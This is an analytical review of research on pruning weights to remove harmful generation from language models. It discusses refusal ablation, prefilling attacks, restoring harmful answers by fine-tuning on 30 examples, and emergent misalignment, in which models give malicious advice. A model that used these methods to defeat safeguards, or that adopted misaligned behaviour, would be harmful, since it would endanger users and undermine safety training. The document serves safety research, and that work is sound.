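Llama's loss consists entirely of false alarms, which would matter a great deal to a moderator. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. At the rates in the table, the intact model would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag 198 harmless messages. The pruned model would catch all 100 and wrongly flag 3,168. (Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than benign counterparts of harmful requests, so both models should do better than this in practice.)

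The pruned Llama model's mistakes resemble its refusals of harmless finance questions, because in both cases it treats an acceptable request as dangerous. Pruning may have only made the model more likely to answer "yes", or it may have weakened the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. A yes-or-no answer can't separate these possibilities, but the probabilities behind it could. If the model still gave "yes" a higher probability for nearly every harmful request than for the benign ones, a new threshold would restore its detection. If the two sets of probabilities overlapped, the model would have lost some of that ability.

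Work on activations gives some independent evidence that a model that refuses a request can still recognise the harm in it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* links refusal to the markup that follows a user's request. Llama-3 refused 96 percent of harmful requests with that markup and 58.9 percent of the same requests without it. Refusal therefore depends partly on processing after the model has read the request, and a model could recognise the harm before that point.

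### Damaging the other abilities

Damage to a model might disrupt harmful generation more easily than explanation, because a usable harmful answer has to be specific, while an explanation of why a request is harmful can be fairly general. To rule this out, researchers need to find damage that impairs explanation but spares generation.

Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to choose weights from explanations and from detection answers, and also measured understanding in the models whose refusal they had disabled:

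| Model | Weights deleted | Harmful generation | Explanation | Harmful requests called harmful | Benign requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Explanation | 0.03 | 1.2 | 17% | 12% |
| | Refusal, 2024 method | 0.78 | 3.8 | 99% | 63% |
| | Refusal, B-TAP variant | 0.73 | 3.0 | 99% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Explanation | 0.51 | 3.7 | 99% | 0% |
| | Detection | 0.07 | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
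| | Refusal, 2024 method | 0.64 | 2.4 | 18% | 12% |
| | Refusal, B-TAP variant | 0.78 | 3.7 | 63% | 0% |

Deleting Llama's explanation weights removed its ability to generate harmful content as well as its ability to explain harm. Its coherence on harmful subjects fell to about 0.24 out of 1, and it mostly stopped answering "yes" or "no" to the detection question. It still answered trivia questions almost as accurately and coherently as before. The deletion seems to have damaged Llama's ability to write anything sensible about harm, whatever the task.

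In Qwen, the same procedure hardly isolated explanation. The explanation score fell to 3.7 after the researchers deleted the weights chosen for explanation, and to 3.9 after they deleted those chosen for harmful generation. Deleting the explanation weights also raised the model's harmfulness score with prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51, and the researchers suggest that some of these weights also help the model to refuse. Detection got worse too. The model answered "no" for only 62 percent of the benign requests and gave no clear answer for the rest.

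Disabling refusal provides better evidence against the idea that generation is merely fragile. After refusal was disabled with the 2024 method, Qwen readily wrote harmful answers, but its explanation score dropped to 2.4, well below the 3.9 it had after losing its harmful-generation weights. Its explanations were often fluent but wrong, citing problems such as unclear wording, expense or spelling mistakes instead of the actual harm. Different deletions can therefore damage either ability while leaving the other at least mostly working.

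This is a double dissociation between generating harm and explaining it, although it comes from deleting refusal weights, not explanation weights. General damage from the 2024 method could partly explain it, but not why the model could still write specific harmful answers.

The explanation scores after the B-TAP variant were low for a different reason. Those models tended to answer the harmful request when the prompt asked them to analyse it. The comparison with the models without harmful-generation weights isn't quite fair, because only those models had a prefilled opening to keep them on the task. With the first ten tokens of an explanation prefilled, the B-TAP models might have scored much higher.

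Refusal and detection interact differently in Llama and Qwen. With refusal disabled by the 2024 method, Llama classified 63 percent of benign requests as harmful, while Qwen classified only 18 percent of harmful requests as harmful. These opposite effects are left for future work, but they make it doubtful that detection works the same way in both models.

### Did pruning remove detection or the word "yes"?

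After the researchers deleted Qwen's detection weights, the model answered "no" to every benign request and to 99 percent of the harmful ones. Its detection score was therefore about 0.5, the same as for a model that can't tell the two apart. But Qwen still refused 81 percent of plain harmful requests, and with prefilling, its explanations scored 4.5. Both results suggest that it could still recognise harm.

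B-TAP may have found weights that help the model answer "yes" to this kind of question. A correct answer about a harmful request is very short, so its loss depends on only a few tokens, and the most important is probably "yes". Deleting the weights that support that token would make the model answer "no" even when it had recognised the harm. This explanation fits the fall in Qwen's average on the six everyday-reasoning benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.51, since one of them, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions.

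Experimenters could ask the pruned model whether each request is harmless, to check whether it has lost the ability to recognise harm or only a tendency to say "yes". If it had lost the ability to recognise harm, its answers would be no better than guesses. If it had lost only the tendency to say "yes", it would answer "no" for both harmful and benign requests, and be right only about the harmful ones.

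In Llama, the researchers couldn't remove detection selectively. As they deleted more weights, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together and eventually collapsed. They conclude that detection in Llama is deeply entangled with the model's core language abilities. That may be right, but detection might also have separable weights that B-TAP can't find from one-word answers. Finding the weights for refusal also took a different selection rule.

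### Thirty examples bring the answers back

A pruned model that can't give a usable answer about a dangerous procedure may have lost the relevant facts, or it may still have them but be unable to use them in an answer. Orgad and colleagues tried to find out which by fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful requests and answers. The examples came from a collection that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had assembled by having people try to provoke harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues checked by hand that the answers were harmful, and chose the learning rate that raised the StrongREJECT score most on the validation requests.

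Fine-tuning restored much of the lost ability. In her February talk, Orgad said that fine-tuning alone might not restore it entirely, but that adding prefilling brought almost all of it back. Some answers scored as high as before, and a few stayed close to zero. She had not tried more than 30 examples and thought that better training might restore more.

The test requests covered many subjects that the model could not have learned from 30 examples. If a fine-tuned model gives correct, specific details on one of those subjects, the details must already have been in the weights that survived pruning. Rapid recovery is therefore good evidence that pruning left much of the knowledge in place.

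Two other experiments support this without training on harmful answers. Without any further training, the pruned Qwen2.5-32B scored only 0.006 on plain harmful requests. After one pass of training on harmless instructions, it scored 0.153 on plain harmful requests from a different collection, compared with 0.224 for the intact model after the same training. The harmless instructions are unlikely to have taught it the missing facts.

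The other experiment added examples of harmful exchanges to the prompt without changing the weights. With 16 examples, the pruned Llama model scored 0.245 and the intact one 0.218. With 256, the pruned model scored 0.239 and the intact one 0.425. The examples restored some of Llama's ability but not all of it. The two pruned Qwen models scored no higher than 0.05 with any number of examples, so restoring their ability seems to require changing their weights.

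Fine-tuning could work by repairing the deleted connections or by bypassing them. Both are possible because the researchers let the zeroed weights change during fine-tuning. Orgad had not tried holding them at zero but suspected that it would make little difference. In an earlier study with another method, she said, researchers had set the same weights back to zero after fine-tuning, and the model had used an alternative path. She also didn't know whether B-TAP would select the same weights if it were run again after recovery. A largely different set would mean that the ability had moved.

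### A second judge for the recovered answers

The researchers read the recovered answers and found that StrongREJECT had overrated some of them. These answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of harmful content but little usable information. Others recommended something harmless, condemned what the model had been asked to praise, or stopped before reaching any substance.

An answer can look specific enough to score well without being correct or complete. Fine-tuning on 30 examples can easily produce such answers, because it quickly teaches a model to comply and use the expected format. Prefilling makes this worse by giving the model a harmful opening, which it can continue on the same subject without adding anything useful.

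The researchers had Command A rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each continuation would be to a malicious person beyond what the prefilled opening provided. After fine-tuning and prefilling, the median score was 9 for each of the three intact models. The pruned models' scores were lower overall, and more of their answers scored between 1 and 4.

The authors published five pairs of answers from Llama to illustrate the difference. StrongREJECT gave the intact model's answers an average score of 0.73 and the pruned model's answers 0.66, although the authors judged each of the pruned model's answers less harmful. In one pair, the pruned model's answer rejected the premise of the request but received the higher score. The pairs are illustrations, so they can't show how often StrongREJECT makes such mistakes.

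The researchers introduced the second judge after noticing the problem, and they did not report comparing its ratings with those of human experts. A fluent but false technical answer could get a high rating from Command A as well as from StrongREJECT. Still, the same judge scored both sets of models, so it is reasonable to believe that the recovered answers were less useful on average.

The answers may have been less useful because pruning destroyed some facts, or because 30 examples were too few to restore the model's ability to assemble them. Fine-tuning the model for longer on a few subjects, then testing it on others, would help to distinguish these explanations. If its answers on the untrained subjects became as useful as the intact model's, that would mean the facts had survived. A more direct test would be to ask the pruned model about individual facts in chemistry or computer security,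 without asking for a harmful answer. Orgad said in February that the team had not looked closely at factual questions about harmful subjects.

### Why this is not unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove what a model learned from particular training data. Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the idea in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Ideally, the model should then behave like one never trained on that data, so the natural comparison is a model retrained from scratch without it. Retraining a large model takes an enormous amount of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation needed by training separate models on separate portions of the data. To remove a record's influence, a developer retrains only the model that was trained on it.

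B-TAP does not meet this standard and was never meant to. A model that had never seen a description of a dangerous procedure could not learn to describe it from 30 examples on other subjects. In her talk, Orgad said that pruning is not an unlearning method and that she had expected the models to relearn.

The same result can even count differently under the two approaches. If a pruned model can still explain in detail how a poison injures someone, Orgad and colleagues can treat that as a success because pruning has left its understanding intact, while a developer who wanted the model to forget poisons would call it a failure.

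### Knowing how and knowing that

The paper connects its results to an old distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that skill does not consist in applying facts. If every intelligent act required a person to consider the right rule first, then considering that rule, which can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, would require considering another rule, and so on without end.

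Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue in *Knowing How* (2001) that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. They also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it. A pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, even though she no longer can.

That second distinction fits the pruned models fairly well. Since 30 examples can restore harmful answers on many subjects, "lost the ability" seems to describe the models better than "lost the knowledge", at least for the answers that recover fully. Saying that the models lost their know-how and kept the facts would overstate the evidence.

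Memory research also provides evidence for the distinction. Cohen and Squire (1980), in *Preserved Learning and Retention of Pattern-Analyzing Skill in Amnesia*, taught people with amnesia to read mirror-reversed words. The patients improved as quickly as people without amnesia and kept the skill for at least three months, even though their memory for facts was impaired and they remembered the words poorly. The pruned models have the reverse pattern, with an impaired skill and at least some surviving facts, so the comparison supports a general separation between skills and facts but not any particular arrangement of weights.

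A more basic problem with the comparison is that a language model writes text in both of its tests, whereas mirror reading and remembering words are plainly different kinds of performance. Explaining a danger takes skill in composing an answer, as giving instructions does, and instructions consist largely of statements of fact. The experiment therefore has no neat counterpart to the distinction between knowing how and knowing that.

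Explaining harm and producing it also require different facts. Many people can explain why malware is dangerous but don't know how to write it, which doesn't mean that they have the same knowledge in one form and lack it in another. To test the distinction, researchers would have to keep the facts the same. They could show a pruned model the steps of a procedure one at a time, out of order and mixed with false statements, and ask it to confirm which are true. They could then ask it to write the procedure. If it could reliably identify the true statements but not put them together, the comparison with knowing how and knowing that would be much closer.

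## How alignment training changes the separation

Orgad and colleagues argue that harmful generation is separable largely because of alignment training, an effect they call mechanistic compression. On their account, a pretrained model uses much the same weights to write harmful text as any other text, but after alignment training, harmful answers depend on fewer weights, and those weights matter less for everything else. In the April preprint, they called the shared mechanism "an artifact of alignment training". In the revised version, they claim only that alignment training makes the separation more pronounced.

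The hypothesis would be wrong if B-TAP separated harmful generation just as well in pretrained models. It would also be doubtful if the advantage of aligned models disappeared once experimenters disabled refusal, because alignment training would then have produced only a refusal that pruning can strengthen. If an equal amount of further training on harmless material had the same effect, the cause would be training in general rather than alignment. Orgad and colleagues partly tested the first two, but not the third.

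"Compression" also suggests more than they measured. They compare how much harm B-TAP can remove from each model for a given loss of utility, but don't report how many weights that took. Harmful generation could become more separable without relying on fewer weights.

### Harm removed within a fixed loss

To compare models, the researchers repeat the search over the cut-offs p and q on each one, using prefilling, but choose the best setting differently. They set a maximum loss, such as 0.05 in TriviaQA accuracy (50 questions in 1,000), discard every setting that exceeds it, and report the largest fall in harmfulness among the rest.

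These are the results for a budget of 0.05. The last column counts warnings as well as outright refusals:

| Model | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction | Refusals and warnings, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.66 | 47.5% | 19%, 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 92.2% | 35%, 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 0.59 | 93.5% | 48%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.17 | 96.3% | 87%, 99% |
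| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 0.59 | 93.4% | 40%, 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.21 | 94.0% | 87%, 88% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.55 | 18.3% | 23%, 13% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.70 | 65.5% | 40%, 83% |

Llama fits the hypothesis best. For the same loss of trivia accuracy, the aligned model's harmfulness fell from 0.58 to about 0.05, while the base model's fell from 0.66 to about 0.35. Even when the researchers allowed a larger accuracy loss of 0.20, the base model's harmfulness fell by only 57.2 percent.

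Still, the base model's harmful generation was partly separable. Pruning removed almost half of its harmfulness while lowering its trivia accuracy by 0.05, which is 8 percent of its original accuracy. If the two abilities depended equally on the same weights, they should have declined by more similar proportions.

Some of the gap between the two Llama models could also come from B-TAP. The method protects weights that matter for Alpaca's instructions and answers, the kind of text an instruction-tuned model writes and a base model mostly doesn't. The harmful answers used to score the base model's weights also began with ten tokens from the aligned model. Both choices could make B-TAP less precise on base models, whether or not their abilities are more entangled.

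### The Qwen base models

The Qwen base models have had no separate alignment training, yet B-TAP removed more than 93 percent of their harmfulness within the same budget, about as much as in the aligned versions.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained examples of refusals. Before pruning, the base models refused or added warnings in response to 40 to 48 percent of the harmful requests, and those rates rose to 79 and 96 percent after pruning. If the models learned to refuse during pretraining, they are not truly unaligned and so are not an exception.

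This is plausible but hard to check, because it is inferred from the models' behaviour rather than from the data itself. The refusal rate before pruning is also a poor guide. An early OLMo-3-7B checkpoint refused or gave warnings 45 percent of the time, which is between the rates for the two Qwen models, but B-TAP reduced its harmfulness by only 46.4 percent. Its refusals fell to 13 percent after pruning, whereas Qwen's rose. The change in refusals therefore distinguishes the models better than the starting rate, but because it results from pruning, it isn't independent evidence of what was in the training data.

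Another possible explanation for the Qwen results is that the base models stopped giving harmful answers mainly because they refused far more often after pruning. The researchers disabled refusal only in instruction-tuned models, so nobody knows how much of the reduction in the Qwen base models would remain with refusal disabled.

### Separation that depends on refusal

Ablating refusal revealed a large difference between Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model without explicit safety training, and the aligned models. With prefilling alone and a budget of 0.10, pruning reduced Mistral's harmfulness by 90.4 percent, nearly as much as Llama-Instruct's. With refusal ablated as well, the reduction was 39.7 percent for Mistral, compared with 97.0 percent for Llama-Instruct and 96.6 and 91.8 percent for the two aligned Qwen models.

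Most of the apparent separability in Mistral evidently came from extra refusals. The model had learned some tendency to refuse, perhaps from refusals in its instruction data, and pruning doubled it.

The successive OLMo-3-7B checkpoints allow a finer comparison. After the main pretraining came midtraining (more pretraining on a selected mixture), an extension to longer texts, and then SFT, DPO and RL:

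| Checkpoint | TriviaQA before pruning | Prefilling only, budget 0.05 | Refusals and warnings, before and after | Refusal ablated, budget 0.05 | Refusal ablated, budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.38 | 37.1% | 33%, 8% | not tested | not tested |
| Midtraining | 0.33 | 46.4% | 45%, 13% | not tested | not tested |
| Long texts | 0.39 | 70.4% | 50%, 58% | not tested | not tested |
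| SFT | 0.43 | 82.4% | 46%, 96% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 0.44 | 98.0% | 79%, 99% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| RL | 0.45 | 99.1% | 87%, 99% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

With prefilling alone, separability rises at every training stage. With refusal ablated, it rises sharply between SFT and DPO. At a budget of 0.10, pruning reduced the harmfulness score to about 0.37 for the SFT model and about 0.04 for the DPO model. Different starting points don't explain this gap, because the three instruction-tuned checkpoints all scored between 0.60 and 0.64 before pruning.

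The size of the break depends on the budget. The April preprint gave budgets as percentages, apparently of each model's own accuracy. With a budget of 10 percent, the reductions were 29.2 percent for SFT, 36.6 percent for DPO and 29.3 percent for RL, so there was hardly any break. For the DPO checkpoint, 10 percent of its accuracy is 0.044. The revised version allows an accuracy loss of 0.05 and reports a reduction of 83.1 percent. If nothing else in the calculation changed, a difference of about six TriviaQA questions raised the DPO reduction from 36.6 to 83.1 percent, and chance alone can shift a TriviaQA score by more than that.

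The figures for the looser budgets are nearly the same in both versions, so the break looks real. However, it comes with a loss of 0.10, or 23 percent of the DPO model's trivia accuracy, which is a large loss for a deletion meant to spare benign abilities.

### A gate first, then a deeper change

Orgad and colleagues infer from the OLMo results that the separation develops in two stages. Early alignment training installs a refusal gate, and pruning at this stage mostly strengthens the gate. Further alignment training reorganises harmful generation itself, so that B-TAP can damage it even when the gate is open. They name DPO as a possible cause of the second stage. The RL checkpoint resembles the DPO checkpoint, which they consider unsurprising because the RL stage included no further refusal training.

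The DPO objective offers one reason why it might reach deeper than SFT. For each pair of answers, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the preferred answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy saved before DPO. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The constant β sets the scale, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start P and N are both 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable or the rejected one less probable.

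If the rejected answer is a full set of harmful instructions, DPO can lower the probability of tokens anywhere in it. SFT on refusals trains only the words of the refusal, so it does little to change how the model continues once a prefilled opening has taken it past the point where it would refuse. This difference would explain the break in the OLMo sequence only if OLMo's preference pairs included harmful rejected answers.

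Some evidence from other models supports this. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that DPO restored safe behaviour across more varied prompts than training by imitation did. But DPO doesn't guarantee any particular change in behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a one-billion-weight Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests, none of which reversed the compliance. In one attempt, the model learned to rank nearly every training pair correctly, yet the text it wrote did not change at all. The model was small, however, and the attempts used few examples.

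### Does alignment training cause the separation?

The revised study's main text calls the results strong evidence that "alignment is what drives this parametric reorganization". The appendix takes a more cautious and better justified position, leaving open whether DPO or something else is responsible, pending a more controlled study.

In every comparison, the aligned model has also had more training. Separability with prefilling had already jumped from 46.4 to 70.4 percent at the OLMo checkpoint trained on longer texts, before any alignment training. Orgad and colleagues point out that refusals after pruning first appeared at the same checkpoint. The refusal rate rose by 8 points at a budget of 0.05, but it didn't change at 0.10 and fell by 7 points at 0.20, while the reduction in harmfulness grew to 77.6 and then 82.4 percent. So extra refusal doesn't explain the separation at that checkpoint,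 and something in ordinary continued training may have contributed.

*Similar Models Learn Differently*, a 2026 experiment on refusal, suggests how researchers could separate the effect of the content of extra training from the effect of its amount. The researchers made copies of a model pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They trained one copy on another 500 million tokens of web text and a second on 500 million tokens that included safety material, and gave a third no extra text. All three then went through the same SFT and DPO. In this setting, DPO eroded the refusals that SFT had taught. The erosion was smallest after the safety text, larger after the web text, and largest with no extra text, so both the content and the amount of extra training made a difference.

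These results do not appear to include an equivalent experiment for harmful generation. It would run DPO for the same number of steps on two copies of OLMo's SFT checkpoint, one with preference pairs about harmful requests and the other with pairs about mathematics or writing style. If B-TAP then separated harmful generation equally well in both copies with refusal ablated, alignment would not be the cause of the change. A third copy, given more SFT on refusals, would show whether the change requires DPO or only longer training.

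Across their models and budgets, Orgad and colleagues report a correlation of 0.656 between harm reduction with prefilling and the rise in refusals after pruning. This is weak evidence of causation. A refusal scores zero for harmfulness, so some correlation is built into the measure. Each of the 14 models also appears three times, once per budget, so the data points are far from independent.

Among the seven instruction-tuned models, the correlation is negative, at about −0.77 for a budget of 0.05 based on the published figures. This is because most of the models that lost the most harmfulness already refused so often that their refusal rates could barely rise. The overall correlation is positive largely because of the pretrained Mistral and early OLMo models, which refused less after pruning and also lost less of their harmfulness.

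The 14 models belong to only four families, and each came from a single training process, so other differences between the families, such as data or architecture, could look like effects of alignment.

The measurements are narrow too. TriviaQA is again the only measure of utility, and the harmful requests come from AdvBench, as did those used to choose the weights. Orgad and colleagues argue that this overlap makes the failures stronger evidence, because B-TAP failed on the less aligned models even with familiar kinds of request. That is fair, but the overlap also makes the successes look better. With refusal ablated and prefilling, the sweep found a setting that removed 97.0 percent of Llama-Instruct's harmfulness on AdvBench. On HEx-PHI, under the same kind of attack, the deletion used in the main experiments lowered the model's score only from 0.67 to 0.35.

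### Larger models separate more cleanly, up to a point

Orgad and colleagues also ran the sweep on Qwen2.5 instruct models of four sizes. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, harmful generation was inseparable from trivia accuracy. B-TAP could separate them in the 7-billion-weight model, but with a significant loss of trivia accuracy. It did best on the models with 14 and 32 billion weights. The researchers suggest that separability emerges as models get larger.

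This trend comes from one model family, Qwen, and from prefilling alone. If larger Qwen models have learned to refuse more reliably, pruning could trigger more refusals in them and make them look more separable. The trend also does not clearly continue to the largest model. At a budget of 0.05, the reduction was slightly greater in the 14-billion-weight model than in the 32-billion-weight model, both with prefilling alone (96.3 against 94.0 percent) and with refusal ablated as well (95.2 against 90.8 percent). Testing whether the trend reflects generation at all would require the refusal-ablated results for the two smaller models, which are missing.

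Size isn't decisive across families either. Llama-Instruct has eight billion weights and OLMo has seven billion. With refusal ablated, both reached reductions of about 95 percent or more at a budget of 0.10.

The researchers warn that harmful capabilities are also more shared in larger models, so adjusting one may affect the others. The size experiment doesn't test this, because it measures how well B-TAP separates harm from trivia. To find out whether malware and hate speech share more weights in a larger model, someone would have to repeat the category-by-category experiment at all four sizes.

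### What preference training does to the weights

Two years before this work, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that DPO left the source of toxic language in place. They studied insults and swearing in text continuations from GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. Martin Wattenberg is an author of both studies.

In each MLP, one matrix holds input patterns and another holds output vectors. When the incoming signal matches a pattern, the MLP adds the corresponding vector to the signal. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then searched for output vectors pointing in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Some of these output vectors made swearwords or insults more probable. Subtracting one of them from the signal in the last layer lowered the model's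 average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, even though each set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original and the toxic vectors were practically unchanged. Small adjustments across many earlier layers had shifted the signal so that it activated the toxic vectors less often.

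DPO's adjustments moved most of the output vectors in the earlier layers in the opposite direction to the shift. Most of the MLP's units are inactive on any given text, and in GPT-2 an inactive unit usually multiplies its output vector by a small negative number instead of zero. This reverses the adjustment, and thousands of reversed adjustments together push the signal away from the toxic patterns. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to generate toxic text without erasing it, and they reversed the effect.

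Other measurements also suggest that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, DPO changed the weights in the web-text and safety-text copies by the same small amount, about 0.17 percent per layer, but eroded refusal more in one than in the other. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version in which the preferred and rejected answers were swapped. Both versions changed nearly every weight, and the total change was the same. This is weaker evidence because the loss in ordinary DPO stayed at about 0.69, its value before any learning.

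DPO could bypass toxicity, leaving the relevant weights alone, and still compress harmful generation into fewer of them. This is possible because B-TAP measures a weight's importance, which can change while the weight itself stays the same. The score is the weight multiplied by its gradient, and the gradient depends on the signal reaching that weight. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives a signal of 0.1 before DPO and 0.4 afterwards. If the loss is equally sensitive to the weight's output in both cases, the score becomes four times as large.

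A bypass could even produce the separation. A pretrained model might be able to write a harmful answer by any of three routes through its layers. Deleting the weights in one route would do little, because the others would compensate. If DPO steered the signal away from two of them, the model would depend on the third, and deleting a few weights there would do far more damage. All three routes would still exist, which would also fit the quick recovery after fine-tuning. This is a conjecture, and GPT-2's swearing is quite different from a modern model's answers to harmful requests.

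Researchers could use OLMo's published checkpoints to test, with fairly little compute, whether DPO changes which weights harmful generation depends on. They would take the weights that B-TAP selects in the DPO checkpoint and delete the weights at the same positions in the SFT checkpoint, with refusal ablated in both. If harmful answers collapsed in the SFT model too, the weights already supported harmful generation before DPO, and DPO only made them easier for B-TAP to find. If the SFT model kept writing harmful answers, DPO changed which weights the model depends on. Measuring how far each weight moved between the checkpoints would then show whether DPO rewrote those weights or left them alone and redirected the signals that pass through them.

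## Emergent misalignment and its own set of weights

The harmful answers discussed so far all respond to harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes its behaviour broadly harmful, so that it can give alarming answers even to innocent questions on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, and practically never before the training.

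Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They replaced the code with three sets of ordinary text containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all three model families they tested (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) became broadly misaligned. Training a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause the effect. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones fixed, and a rank-1 adapter adds the product of one column and one row to a matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

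*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2 out of 100.

Orgad and colleagues used Turner's three datasets to test whether emergent misalignment also depends on a small set of weights. They left out the insecure code dataset because, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, it causes emergent misalignment only in models built for coding.

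### What counts as emergent misalignment

The researchers ask each model eight open-ended questions in two formats, free-form and templated. GPT-4o gives every answer one score for alignment and another for coherence. An answer counts as emergent misalignment if it meets three conditions:

- its alignment score is below 30;
- its coherence score is above 50;
- it falls outside the subject of the fine-tuning data.

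The third condition exists because one of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck. A model trained on risky financial advice will probably answer with more of the same, as it was trained to do. The researchers apply the condition by using a classifier to check whether the answer relates to the training subject, comparing the probabilities it gives to "1" and "0".

The rate can fall when answers fail any of the three conditions, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better alignment. Suppose that 25 of a model's 100 answers qualify after financial training. If pruning only made ten of them mention money, the rate would drop to 15 percent, although the answers were no better aligned. The same would happen if ten answers became incoherent. The alignment scores therefore need checking separately.

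Eight questions is also a small sample. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. If most of a model's bad answers come from two or three questions, a large change in the overall rate may reflect changes in only those answers.

### Pruning before the bad training

Orgad and colleagues split each dataset of 6,000 examples into 1,000 for choosing weights and 5,000 for training. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the 5,000 examples and have it answer the 1,000 reserved prompts. B-TAP scores the weights on those answers in the usual way. The researchers then delete the selected weights from the original model, which has not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Finally, they fine-tune this pruned model on the 5,000 examples and compare it with an unpruned model fine-tuned on the same examples.

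Pruning happens before the model is trained on the bad examples, so it can't erase what the model learns from them. If the pruned model is less misaligned after that training, the spread of misalignment must have depended on something already in the original weights.

Pruning reduced misalignment outside the training subject, as the published examples from Qwen2.5-14B illustrate. After training on bad medical advice, the unpruned model responded to a complaint about a husband with malicious suggestions and scored 0.07 for alignment. The pruned model suggested couples therapy and scored 89.77. After extreme-sports training, answers to a question about making a quick buck scored 6.87 without pruning and 80.02 with it. After financial training, answers to a bored user scored 1.36 without pruning and 64.25 with it. All three answers given after pruning also scored above 86 for coherence, so they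 were better aligned and not just incoherent. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often pruning works this well.

As a control, the researchers deleted random weights, matched to the selected ones as in the harmful-generation experiments. The three random draws did not reduce emergent misalignment.

The researchers also tested whether removing weights found with one subject, such as medical advice, would reduce the misalignment caused by training on another. It did in most of the 18 cases (six ordered pairs of subjects in each of three models). Because there were exceptions, the evidence supports partly shared weights rather than a single set behind all emergent misalignment. In all three models, the sets for different subjects also overlapped more with one another than with the weights for answering trivia questions.

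Trivia is again a weak baseline, because all three datasets consist of advice. Good medical advice would be a better control. Researchers could run B-TAP on good answers to the same 1,000 medical prompts, delete the weights it selected, and train the model on the bad advice. If emergent misalignment fell just as much, the weights would have little to do with misalignment as such.

### What the deletion costs

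Deleting weights for emergent misalignment sometimes damages other abilities more than deleting harmful-generation weights does. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-14B, which became significantly worse at coding when the researchers used the extreme-sports data to choose the weights. They suggest that the particular cut-offs may be to blame, and the published settings lend this some support. Each cell below gives the share of weights selected as candidates for deletion (q), followed by the share protected (p):

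| Text used to choose the weights | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.004%, 0.07% | 0.001%, 0.01% | 0.0007%, 0.007% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.01%, 0.1% | 0.002%, 0.01% | 0.001%, 0.01% |
| Extreme sports | 0.004%, 0.07% | 0.002%, 0.005% | 0.001%, 0.005% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.004%, 0.07% | 0.001%, 0.005% | 0.001%, 0.005% |

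For extreme sports in Qwen2.5-14B, B-TAP selected about 280,000 candidates and protected only about 700,000 weights. That is 40 candidates for every 100 protected weights, the highest ratio in the table, compared with 10 for every 100 for harmful answers in the same model. Coding may therefore have suffered because B-TAP protected too few weights. A run with the usual amount of protection would show whether the model could keep its coding ability and still resist the spread.

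### Learning the bad advice without spreading it

A possible mundane explanation for these results is that pruning left the model unable to learn bad medical advice, so it had no bad habit that could spread to other topics.

Orgad and colleagues checked this by giving the models the 1,000 reserved prompts again. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour in the training data, such as giving bad medical advice. Models that had not been trained on this data averaged 0.54 or less. After training, the pruned and unpruned models both scored high, and their scores were nearly the same.

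This is a demanding test because answers to these same prompts had determined which weights to delete, so any damage to the narrow behaviour should have been greatest on them. The prompts were also absent from the 5,000 training examples, which means the pruned models had learned to give bad advice on new questions within the subject rather than just memorising answers.

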